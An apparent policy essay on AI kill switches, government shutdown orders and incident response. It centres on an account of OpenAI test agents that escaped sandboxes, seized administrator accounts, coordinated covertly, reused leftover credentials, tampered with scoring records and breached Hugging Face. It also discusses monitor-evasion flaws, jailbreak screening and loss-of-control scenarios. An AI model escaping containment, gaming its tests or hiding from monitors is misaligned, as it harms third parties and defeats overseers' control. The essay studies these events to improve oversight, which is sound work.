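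An Indian security executive quoted in Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* said the shutdown had broken the assumption that anyone who licenses the best technology can keep using it. R Street expects other countries to see it as a reason to build their own AI or find other suppliers. If they do, each use of an American kill switch will leave fewer people using AI that the United States can shut down.

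Some of the order's drawbacks also remained after it ended. To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also rejects more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable then passes the rejected request to Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer, but from a weaker model.

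### Political misuse and attacks on the switch

The Trump administration was already in dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was challenging the label in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

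This doesn't prove that officials acted out of spite. Amazon, whose report started the affair, was a major investor in Anthropic, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks. But when an official can act by private letter without published criteria, outsiders can't easily tell a response to a real emergency from a punishment. More broadly, R Street worries that any later administration can now use this power against companies it finds inconvenient.

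Even an unused power can put pressure on companies. In June an executive order set up a voluntary scheme under which developers may show the government their models up to 30 days before release. When Kessler was asked what would make the next developer take part, he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that hears this may feel it has to take part.

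Thierer also objects on free speech grounds, and considers any government kill switch for a communications technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if officials abuse it. A 2010 US proposal for an emergency "internet kill switch" failed partly because of similar fears, and because critics thought it would create a single point of failure.

Supporters of a statute reply that the government already has a badly designed kill switch. Rozenshtein wants Congress to replace it with clear standards and a defined process. A few days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had similarly called for a power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. H.R. 9917 would be an improvement by these standards, because an official would have to identify an incident and defend the decision in court.

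However, it would be an improvement only if officials had to use it. Unless Congress also restricted the use of export controls against AI models, an official who couldn't find a covered incident could send another letter. The bill's loss-of-control clause is also so broad that an official with a grudge might find an incident at almost any large developer.

The risk of attack depends on who controls the switch. Under H.R. 9917, each company would operate its own, so there would be no central control for an intruder to seize. An attacker could still impersonate the government. According to Axios, the first demand on 12 June was a phone call that set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. A fraudster might make the same kind of call, so companies would need a reliable way to authenticate an order and enough time to do so.

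### Would companies stop at the minimum?

Thierer also fears that a legal duty would produce a "false baseline of safety". Companies that now compete to be safer might do only what the law requires. For example, a developer could pass an inspection by showing that it can close its endpoint, without checking whether its agents keep working through someone else's model.

He supports this with the case of drones. American regulators demanded years of approvals and paperwork, while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market. In some African countries drones deliver blood to remote villages, which he says American law forbids. But he is objecting to required approval before use, which is precaution. The drone case is a better argument against licensing AI models than against H.R. 9917, because a duty to be able to stop a product doesn't keep it off the market. A company that already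 has that ability can go on selling as before.

Whether companies would treat a legal minimum as the most they need to do depends on what they would do without it. OpenAI built its Control Room switch before any American law required one, so some developers evidently have their own reasons to invest in shutdown. Those reasons would still exist after the bill passed, and a developer that had made no preparations would have to make some. The danger Thierer describes is greatest if inspectors only check paperwork. Regular drills would reduce it, because a company can't easily fake the time it takes to stop a working system.

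Besides fixing one jailbreak after the June order, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, announced a team to watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock, and invited outside researchers to submit them. But it did so while negotiating to get its models back, so these steps are better evidence of what a company will do under pressure than of how it would treat a permanent legal duty.

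### Tests and models that nobody has released

H.R. 9917 exempts structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach. Lieu and Moran drafted the bill before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, which may explain the poor fit. The timing also weakens the concern, reported by Reason, that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident".

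The exemption is sensible because testers deliberately try to make models disobey, hide their abilities or interfere with monitoring. Without it, Congress would penalise the testing it wants to encourage, because a developer that tested thoroughly would have to report covered incidents every week, while a careless one would have nothing to report.

That reasoning applies only while the test stays contained. Once an agent reaches another company's computers, it puts people at risk who never agreed to take part. Ending the exemption at that point would deal with the testing problem but still leave out unreleased models. To cover those, Congress would have to define a covered system by what it can do or by the computing used to build it, instead of by who can buy it. Developers would then need a tested shutdown capability for their research systems, which may be their most capable and least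 understood.

Export controls would not have filled this gap. An order like Lutnick's could have barred OpenAI's foreign employees from the unreleased model, but American staff could have kept running the test.

### How likely must the harm be?

All these objections affect either the cost of a shutdown or the chance that it works. An invented example shows how much they matter. Suppose a widely used model is worth $50 million a day to its users, none of whom has a substitute ready, and a shutdown lasts 18 days, as it did in June. The outage costs $0.9 billion. Officials fear an attack that would do $100 billion of damage, and they think a shutdown would prevent it half the time. Let *p* be the probability that the attack will happen if they do nothing. The order is worth its cost, on average, if:

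*p* × 0.5 × $100 billion > $0.9 billion

This is true once *p* exceeds 1.8%. More generally, the threshold is the cost of the outage divided by the product of the harm and the chance that the shutdown works. The table keeps the outage cost at $0.9 billion and varies the other two.

| Chance that the shutdown works | Harm of $10 billion | Harm of $100 billion | Harm of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
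| 100% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 50% | 18% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 1% | Never worthwhile | 90% | 9% |

If officials always ordered a shutdown at the 1.8% threshold, 55 of every 56 orders would target a model that was not going to cause the harm. Because a shutdown works only half the time, the government would need about 111 orders to prevent one attack. Those orders would cost $100 billion in total, the same as the damage from the attack.

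The false alarm rate therefore determines whether a policy of issuing orders is worthwhile. Suppose officials receive 1,000 warnings about AI models, of which five are genuine. Acting on every warning would be a mistake, since each has only a 0.5% chance of being genuine, so officials test each model first. If the test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, it flags about 104 models, of which 4.5 on average are dangerous. That is 4.3%, well above the threshold. But if the test wrongly flags 30% of the harmless models, it flags 303 in total and only 1.5% of those are dangerous, so orders based on it would cost more than they saved.

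Better evidence can therefore make a kill switch useful rather than harmful. Anthropic and several other companies have begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is for others to find. Regulators could use the scale to reduce false alarms, though they would have reason to check the scores themselves, since the companies benefit from low ones.

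A shutdown may become less effective while officials gather evidence. Suppose one more day of investigation would show for certain whether the attack is coming, but would reduce the chance that a shutdown works from 50% to 30%. Waiting would let officials avoid shutdowns over false alarms. With these numbers, ordering the shutdown at once is better only if *p* is above about 4.3%. Below that, waiting is better. If the delay would make the shutdown useless, the threshold goes back to 1.8%, which is Hoefer's case for acting early. In practice, though, a day of investigation may settle very little. Anthropic and the government spent about two weeks reviewing Amazon's report.

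Cheaper measures also change the answer. Suppose the developer could slow the model down at a cost of $0.1 billion, with a 20% chance of preventing the attack. This would be worthwhile if the probability of an attack were at least 0.5%, and a full shutdown would be better only above about 2.7%. Customers who prepare for an outage also make it easier to justify switching off a dangerous system early. If they could make up two-thirds of the loss by switching to another model, a full shutdown would cost $0.3 billion and its threshold would fall to 0.6%.

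The dispute over Fable 5 was largely about whether a shutdown would work. Suppose the danger was real, but nine in ten attackers would have turned to another model. A shutdown with a 50% chance of working would then have only a 5% chance, and the threshold would rise to 18%. The order could therefore have been unjustified, as Anthropic argued, even if the jailbreak was dangerous, as Sacks argued.

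A system that resists shutdown could raise the threshold further and might also do the most damage. If a shutdown has only a 2% chance of working, officials need a 45% probability of a $100 billion harm to justify it. The harm would have to reach $2.5 trillion to bring the threshold back to 1.8%. If human extinction were assigned a dollar figure so large that any order seemed worthwhile, the answer would depend almost entirely on guesses about the probability of extinction and whether the switch would work at all.

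A full shutdown may never be justified for small harms. H.R. 9917 allows an order after unintended behaviour causes $100 million of economic damage. Preventing another $100 million of damage would not be worth a $0.9 billion outage, even if the damage were certain and the shutdown sure to work. The secretary would need a reason to expect much greater damage, or a much cheaper way to stop the system. The bill's requirement that orders be proportionate supports this conclusion, but the bill gives officials no method for comparing the harm prevented with the cost of a shutdown.

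The calculation also leaves out what the developer would have done without an order. Suppose the evidence convinces developers to voluntarily stop three of the 4.5 dangerous models among the 104 that the better test flagged, and none of the harmless ones. That leaves the government with about 101 models to consider, of which 1.5 are dangerous. The probability that a remaining model is dangerous falls back to about 1.5%, and further orders aren't worth issuing. If developers instead dispute genuine warnings as often as false ones, because a shutdown loses them money either way, the probability stays at 4.3% and the orders are worthwhile.

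## What should an emergency plan for AI contain?

In an emergency plan for AI, an organisation assigns in advance the jobs needed before and after a shutdown. Before anyone can use a kill switch, somebody has to notice that the AI system is misbehaving, judge how serious the trouble is and have the authority to act. Afterwards, somebody has to warn the people affected, keep their services running and decide when the system may restart.

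In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. This is the best-documented case to check such a plan against. The table combines dates from OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees agents using the internet without permission | |
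| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the test continue | |
| 5 to 7 July | Responders repair a server that agents had taken over, and tests resume | |
| 11 to 13 July | Nobody notices the breach | Agents break into production systems |
| Week of 13 July | | Staff detect the intruder and remove it |
| 16 July | | The company announces the breach without knowing its source |
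| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises another alert | |
| 20 July | Staff stop the tests and link them to the breach | Staff confirm the link |
| 21 July | The company says its models were responsible | |

### Detection and severity

OpenAI had three warnings before the breach. In May, the team that saw agents on the internet also saw one using a shared server as a message board. Responders traced the alert of 27 June to the same board. On 5 July, after the server crashed, they found that agents had gained administrator control of it. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about the message board or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

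The monitoring had therefore partly worked, but nobody had put the warnings together. A planner can reduce this problem by having every team record odd behaviour in one place, where a single person reads all of it. To that person, three minor-looking reports about the same server would look like one serious report.

Responders also need a severity scale, and damage so far is a poor basis for one. On 27 June no outsider had been harmed as far as anyone knew, so a scale based on damage would have put the alert near the bottom. OpenAI is now drawing up a scale based on what the model tried to do. Its triggers include attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security controls. The home-care agency could do the same. Its dispatcher would correct and note a mistake such as the scheduling agent sending a nurse to the wrong street,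 but would treat an unauthorised rule change by the agent as serious, even if every patient got a visit.

Hugging Face detected the intruder with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts and looks for connections between them. But the agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, much as the pharmacy's faulty update went unnoticed from Friday to Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

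### Who may stop the system

On 27 June, the decision fell to the on-call staff, who advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI's new procedure makes that decision harder to reach, because responders now need a reason to let a test continue rather than a reason to stop it. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

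The rule will cause some needless pauses. Suppose a laboratory gets 100 severe alerts a year, of which one is genuine, and its staff clear 80 of the 99 false ones in time. The other 19 each stop some work. If each pause costs $200,000, the total is $3.8 million a year. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing alone to investigate the breach, so avoiding one such investigation a year would pay for the pauses. With ten times as many false alarms, the pauses would cost $38 million, and tired responders would be tempted to clear alarms without checking them carefully.

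OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a pause might come an hour after detection. That would have been fast enough in July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents took just under 13 hours to get from a first foothold in Hugging Face's systems to administrator control. An hour could be too long for a quicker attack, and the pause could come even later if nobody answers the alert. OpenAI says it is working on a way to end a test automatically when staff don't respond.

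The company also claims that its current monitoring, which reads the reasoning that models write out as they work, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been by about 10 July, nine days earlier than the alert that led OpenAI to find out what had happened. The claim is plausible, but the company expanded the monitoring after the incident, when its staff knew what to look for. A fairer test would use incidents they hadn't seen. An early alert also helps only if people act on it, and the June alert came two weeks before the breach but did not prevent it.

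OpenAI plans to specify who may pause an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Different people can hold these powers. At the home-care agency, stopping the scheduling agent by mistake creates a few hours of typing, so any dispatcher on duty should be able to do it alone. Restarting a faulty agent could put patients at risk, so the plan might require a second signature from someone who is not under pressure to clear the backlog.

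### Containment and notice

Containment limits what a system can still do. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 folders that the models used as a message board. The same day, they blocked the test from running anywhere and cut off outside network access. They didn't finish shutting down all known work with that family of models until 23 July, and on 29 July staff found and stopped one more version. They might have finished sooner with an up-to-date list of every copy and where it was running.

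Before responders reopen a system, they have to find and remove whatever an intruder has left behind, because closing the routes they know about isn't enough. After the crash of 4 July, OpenAI tried to contain its agents by rebuilding the server, withdrawing the shared password they had abused and blocking the routes they had used. The new server came online early on 6 July, and less than two days later agents had found another way through it to the internet. On 19 July, agents running on a different model used key material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access.

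Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, while it was still assessing the damage, and advised users to replace their access tokens. Users could protect themselves without knowing who the intruder was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew the source was another AI company.

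The two companies identified the source of the intrusion almost by accident. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected. Three days later it wrote again about some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because the intruder had used them. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the address of an OpenAI server. Each company held part of the answer, and they might have identified the source sooner if each had a named contact at the other responsible for comparing evidence.

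OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Contacting that many organisations requires staff and a list of addresses.

### Keeping services and responders working

OpenAI says the incident did not affect the availability of its products, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. Neither company had to move customers to a fallback, so the breach is weak evidence about continuity of service. The home-care agency's plan would need to include a fallback, with a printed list of urgent visits, a rota of people who can assign nurses by hand and a limit on how many hours they can do so.

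The breach showed that responders can lose access to their own tools. After commercial models refused to process records full of attack commands, Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The analysis took hours, and the company says it would usually take days. It advises choosing and testing such a model before an incident. Running the model locally also keeps stolen passwords in the records from leaving the organisation's computers.

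Axios reports that the agents could read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring. An intruder with that kind of access might be able to hide its activity from responders or read their plans. Responders should have a way to talk and keep records that doesn't depend on the systems they are investigating.

### Restarting and learning

Restarting took much longer than stopping, as it did after the suspension of Fable 5. OpenAI immediately paused its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, safer way to run code, then examined each remaining type of work separately. Some training stopped for two weeks, including part of the training for Astra, its next flagship model. Smaller jobs then resumed under stricter controls. OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement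 learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success, only on 28 August, 39 days after the first containment measures.

Customers kept their products during these weeks, so the delay mainly affected the company that had caused the incident. Such a company will be under pressure to restart early, so a plan should state what the company must show before it can restart.

On 20 September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again, because one of its research models had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Teams of AI agents then tried to break out of the strengthened environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's findings that the agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated in ways the barriers should have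 prevented. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described this exercise three weeks after the restart. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit, and the September escape came less than a month after the large run restarted under new safety requirements. OpenAI had evidently reduced a risk it could not eliminate, so the quality of its response matters at least as much as the strength of its barriers.

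Outside review helps because a company may overlook or play down its own mistakes. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the July breach and gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts. But Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI limited their review to events between 7 and 13 July. That left out both the missed warnings and the response. In a separate review, the two groups found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but as of October the groups had not verified this.

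### What governments would do in a loss of control

Hugging Face and OpenAI could handle the July breach without a government shutting anything down. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a framework published in May, Gruetzemacher (2026) plans for much worse incidents. He covers only cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Where control can still be regained, he matches the response to the incident's cause and severity.

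Some losses of control are accidental. For example, trading agents might react to one another faster than people can follow, with none of them trying to escape. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for these cases, because disconnecting the agents from one another ends the problem. He compares the circuit breakers to the rules that halt American stock trading when prices plunge. Other losses are adversarial, meaning that the AI deliberately works against human control and adapts to whatever people do. For these he recommends increasingly severe measures, which officials keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

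| Severity | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no major restrictions on infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, isolation, points at which a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, use of other AI against it |
| Class 1: serious restrictions | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response |
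| Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries | Shutdown of power and production |

The July breach would rank at or below Class 0. Gruetzemacher's example of that class is an agent in a data centre that spreads malicious software until people detect it, shut down that copy and move further tests somewhere safer. Events two months later closely resembled this example.

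It is harder to say whether the breach was accidental or adversarial. OpenAI calls the agents' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve a test, but the agents also worked around controls and tampered with records to fool the test's scoring system. Responders using the framework would have to choose between the two columns early, and on 16 July Hugging Face didn't even know whose agents they were. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and admits that telling the two types apart matters a great deal in practice. In Class 0, a planner could avoid the problem by using the measures in both columns at once, since they take little effort, but a mistake in the higher classes would have far worse consequences.

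Gruetzemacher calls the step after containment threat neutralisation, which means removing the threat before lifting the restrictions. If officials skip this step, they end up back where they started, as OpenAI did on a small scale when it rebuilt its server in July. An adversarial system might hide copies of itself on thousands of home devices and restart when the networks are reconnected. Gruetzemacher thinks the surest remedy is to leave some networks disconnected indefinitely or replace them, but he doubts anyone would accept this.

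### Preparing for the damage done by containment

A government that shuts down networks or power stations to stop an AI system will hurt people too. Food and medicine supplies depend on digital networks, and some patients need electric equipment to stay alive. Gruetzemacher says the damage that triggers a measure should be on the same scale as the damage the measure would do. He therefore wants countries to prepare for the effects of their own emergency measures, starting with food, medicines and backup power.

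Stockpiles and offline payment systems would also lower the probability of harm needed to justify a shutdown, just as a substitute model does for a developer's customers. Gruetzemacher expects leaders to be more willing to act when they know society can cope. But they may also be more willing to act on a false alarm, so good evidence is just as necessary when containment is less disruptive.

He also thinks such preparations might deter an AI system that was planning to seize control, though nobody can currently test this. The better reason to buy the stockpiles is that they would also help in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack.

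Gruetzemacher is more hopeful than Baum about recovering from an encounter with a superintelligent AI. He argues that people don't have to outsmart such a system if their defences rely on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can overcome. For example, robots could be built to stop working unless people regularly renewed a cryptographic permission in their hardware, and power stations could have manual shutdowns that no software can bypass. He calls these measures politically tractable but says it is unclear which organisation could manage the work. A system for shutting off a country's power by hand would also need careful protection against saboteurs.

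Gruetzemacher builds on several papers from RAND. By his account, Somani and colleagues (2025) stress that organisations must be ready and able to coordinate, while Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) set out the institutions a government would need first. Michael Vermeer looked at technical ways to stop an AI that had already spread around the world. He found that shutting down the entire global network would be particularly difficult, and also considered releasing a "hunter/killer" AI to track down the first one. Gruetzemacher notes that the hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as the AI it was hunting, which would give officials a second system to worry about.

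### Agreements made before a crisis

Few governments will negotiate well during an emergency. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that competition between the United States and China makes binding rules on AI close to impossible for now. They expect a crisis to create a brief opening, as the Chernobyl disaster did for nuclear safety norms and the 2007–08 financial crisis did for bank regulation. They want governments to have the documents and institutions ready when that opening comes.

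Proposed emergency plans for AI include draft treaties with agreed limits on unacceptable risks, which governments could adopt quickly. Public AI safety institutes, many of which now only advise or monitor, would get formal powers to respond to a crisis. Governments would also set in advance the conditions that trigger those powers, subject to democratic oversight. For example, the powers might take effect if an AI agent has entered another company's systems and its developer can't stop it within an hour. The institute could then demand the developer's records for three days without first arguing about whether the incident was serious enough.

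Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises don't reliably produce good rules, and cite the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. Their case studies suggest that governments do better when they can build on existing institutions and technical expertise. This point holds even if a major opportunity for a treaty never comes, because a safety institute with trained staff would also be useful in a small incident.

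They also recommend back-channels between rival countries. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, says the July breach would have caused an international crisis if the agents had come from a Chinese company. In such a case, a channel would let American officials ask whether the attack was deliberate before deciding how to respond.

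But the other government can only report what it knows. If Hugging Face had asked OpenAI on 16 July whether its agents were responsible, OpenAI might honestly have said that it had no evidence they were. A Chinese official in the same position could sincerely deny responsibility and be proved wrong four days later. Both sides would need to treat the first answer as provisional and agree to keep checking.

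### Duties to report

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the law lists involve actual injury, death or catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

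The July breach injured nobody, so it would have to fit that exception. The agents tried to deceive the scoring system, but lawyers could argue for a long time about whether that counted as evading their developer's controls and how much it added to the risk of catastrophe.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice under the Act suggests reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. For high-risk systems, the Act itself sets a general limit of 15 days, shortened to ten after a death and two after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

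These deadlines start when the company becomes aware of an incident, as would the 15-day deadline in H.R. 9917. OpenAI met all of them by publishing its account one day after it made the connection. But the deadlines would not have helped during the week when OpenAI didn't know, or with the alert in June. A duty to report near misses might have helped, because OpenAI would have had to explain an escape attempt to an outsider while there was still time to ask why the test was continuing. Regulators would then receive many more reports and need people able to read them.

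### Why emergency plans fail

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters such as oil spills and nuclear war, written by organisations with little experience of such events. Clarke coined the term "fantasy documents" for these plans and argued that they serve mainly to persuade the public and regulators that somebody is in control. Such a plan can do more harm than having none, because people accept dangers they would otherwise have questioned.

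The highest levels of Gruetzemacher's table are open to this criticism. Nobody has shut down power across several countries to stop an AI system, and he acknowledges that a usable framework will require much more work. The lower levels are different because companies regularly stop agents and replace credentials, and can measure how long this takes.

Emergency powers also tend to outlast emergencies. President Jimmy Carter declared a US national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents kept renewing it for more than 40 years. A government that gained the power to inspect or stop AI systems during a crisis might find it useful for other purposes afterwards. Lawmakers can limit this risk by making each use of the power expire after a few days unless a court or legislature extends it, but H.R. 9917 does not require this.

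Responders outside the company may also lack the information they need. Wilkinson and colleagues note that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures. In July, METR and Redwood saw what OpenAI agreed to show them. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that two weeks after the breach it was still unclear if and when the FBI had been told. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, which may help to establish responsibility but came five weeks too late to help contain the breach. Officials who may need a company's records within an hour have to arrange access and learn to read them beforehand.

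Exercises can expose these weaknesses, but they help only if somebody acts on the results. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana rehearsed their response to a fictional hurricane, Pam, that flooded New Orleans. They had not finished the resulting plans when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. In 2024, the American cybersecurity agency CISA held two discussion exercises on AI incidents, which led to a guide on how companies and officials can share information voluntarily. These discussions help people learn whom to call, but participants don't have to stop a working system.

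OpenAI's exercise in September tested its technical barriers much more severely and found real faults. A company needs a different exercise to find out whether a tired engineer will pause an expensive training run at three in the morning when she can't prove that an alarm is false. It can stage an alarm without warning and time the response. It also has to make clear beforehand that nobody will be blamed for an unnecessary pause.

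## How can the two approaches be combined?

An engineer who pauses a training run is one of many people who can limit the harm from an AI model. Other people have already decided what behaviour to reward, which passwords to give the model and whether its computers can reach the internet. Once the run is paused, someone has to find out what the model did and repair the damage. Safety engineers, especially in the oil and chemical industries, show prevention, emergency response and repair on a single drawing called a bow-tie diagram.

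The knot in the middle of a bow-tie diagram is the event engineers want to avoid, such as an AI agent getting out of its test environment. Lines connect the knot to possible causes on the left and possible consequences on the right, and the engineers mark barriers across each line. The barriers on the left should stop a cause from leading to the event, while those on the right contain the damage or help people recover. For the escaped agent, one cause is a badly configured network rule, and a second firewall is a barrier against it. One consequence is a break-in at another company, and the barriers on that line include an alarm, a kill switch and a way to cancel stolen passwords.

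Risk analysts work mostly on the left side of the diagram and resilience planners mostly on the right, but what falls on each side depends on where they put the knot. If the knot is the break-in instead of the escape, the alarm and the kill switch move to the left because they now come before the event. The dispute over whether resilience belongs to risk analysis therefore matters less here, since the diagram needs the same barriers either way. Each organisation also needs its own diagram. The break-in of July 2026 was a consequence for OpenAI, whose agents had escaped, but it was the central event for Hugging Face.

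Suppose agents try to escape 20 times a year. The barriers on the left stop 90% of the attempts, and those on the right stop 80% of the escapes before they do harm. This leaves two escapes a year, of which an average of 0.4 are harmful, assuming that the two sets of barriers fail independently. If in one attempt out of ten the agent finds an administrator's password that disables both sets, two attempts a year lead to harmful escapes and the other 18 lead to another 0.36. The total is then 2.36, almost six times as high. Such a password is a realistic worry, because in July OpenAI's agents could read credentials for the company's own security sensors.

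OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a layered system in which, if one layer fails, others should prevent harm, limit it or raise an alarm. During training, when the company is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on monitoring and sandboxes (closed environments for running the model). Alignment and system-level controls become more important as the model gains wider access. Anyone assessing such a system should check which passwords, servers or monitoring tools its layers share.

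### What each approach supplies to the other

Risk analysis helps planners decide how readily to act on an alarm, using the same calculation as for government shutdown orders. If a pause costs $200,000 and would prevent $10 million of damage from a real escape, staff should pause whenever the chance that the alarm is genuine exceeds 2%. For a model that could do $50 million of damage, the threshold falls to 0.4%.

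OpenAI tightened its own rules in August for a similar reason. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company decided on 7 August that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and then extended its 30-minute rule for clearing alarms to all use of the model with tools. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, so a company has reason to concentrate it where the danger is greatest.

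OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies the same idea to whole models. OpenAI says it will not release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, the company also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

Risk analysis can also help planners choose which failures to rehearse. Many organisations keep a risk register, a list of known risks with their likelihood and severity, and Linkov suggests adding a resilience matrix to it. The matrix has columns for the stages prepare, absorb, recover and adapt, and rows for the physical, information, cognitive and social sides of the system. A hospital that uses AI to sort emergency patients might do well in the physical row because it has spare computers. But its entry for cognitive recovery might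 be blank because nobody on the night shift has ever sorted patients without the software. If the register also lists an outage as fairly likely, the hospital should rehearse an outage first.

Linkov's programme also includes reverse stress testing. Testers start from an unacceptable outcome, such as 12 hours without drug records, and look for combinations of failures that would produce it. They can then give the risk analyst scenarios that were missing from the register.

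Analysts can use real incidents to correct the estimates. When one of OpenAI's agents got round its internet restrictions on 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI met its 30-minute target for detection, but took about five times as long to stop the run as its rule gives staff to clear an alarm. An analyst who had assumed that OpenAI could stop an agent within an hour of its escape should now allow nearly three. One incident can't establish a typical delay, but it is better evidence of how long OpenAI takes to stop an agent than a target is.

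The July breach led OpenAI to conclude that it should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain its most capable models. It now thinks developers should train such models without live internet access.

### Does strong resilience permit less precaution?

Marchant and Stevens claim that a society with strong resilience measures can rely less on precaution when it adopts a promising technology. Suppose a hospital can start using an AI service now or spend a year testing it first. Waiting would lose $2 million in benefits but prevent a failure that would cost $20 million. On average, waiting is worthwhile if the chance of that failure is above 10%. If the hospital already has a fallback that limits the cost of a failure to $5 million, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance is above 40%, so in this case the hospital can rely less on precaution, as Marchant and Stevens claim.

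The main objection is that protection leads people to put more at risk. In the 1940s the American geographer Gilbert White argued that flood defences encouraged people to build on land that could still flood, a pattern now called the levee effect. If a levee reduces floods from one in ten years to one in a hundred, but the number of houses behind it then grows more than tenfold, the average yearly damage is higher than before, and any flood that comes over the levee is far worse. In New Orleans, for example, the federal government strengthened the levees after Hurricane Betsy flooded the city in 1965, and developers built new suburbs behind them. Hurricane Katrina flooded many of those suburbs in 2005.

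A levee is a preventive barrier, so its history is at least as much a warning about prevention as about recovery. Greater exposure also has benefits, since people live in those houses. Suppose the hospital doubles its use of the AI service because it feels safe enough with its fallback. Waiting would now forgo $4 million and a failure would cost $10 million, so the threshold stays at 40%. But if the hospital also dismisses the staff who ran the fallback, a failure costs $40 million and the threshold returns to 10%. The threshold drops because the fallback is lost, which can also happen without dismissals if staff stop practising.

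The objection is also stronger when the people who create the exposure don't bear the loss. A developer who sells the houses before the flood, or a software company whose customers suffer the outage, has little reason to limit the exposure. Researchers have studied the levee effect mainly on floodplains, and how strongly it applies to AI is uncertain.

The hospital example also shows why Marchant and Stevens make an exception for irreversible harm. If nobody can recover from the failure, the fallback doesn't reduce the $20 million cost, and the threshold stays at 10%. Their claim therefore has to be about a particular harm, so coping well with computer outages in hospitals doesn't give a country a reason to relax its rules on engineered viruses.

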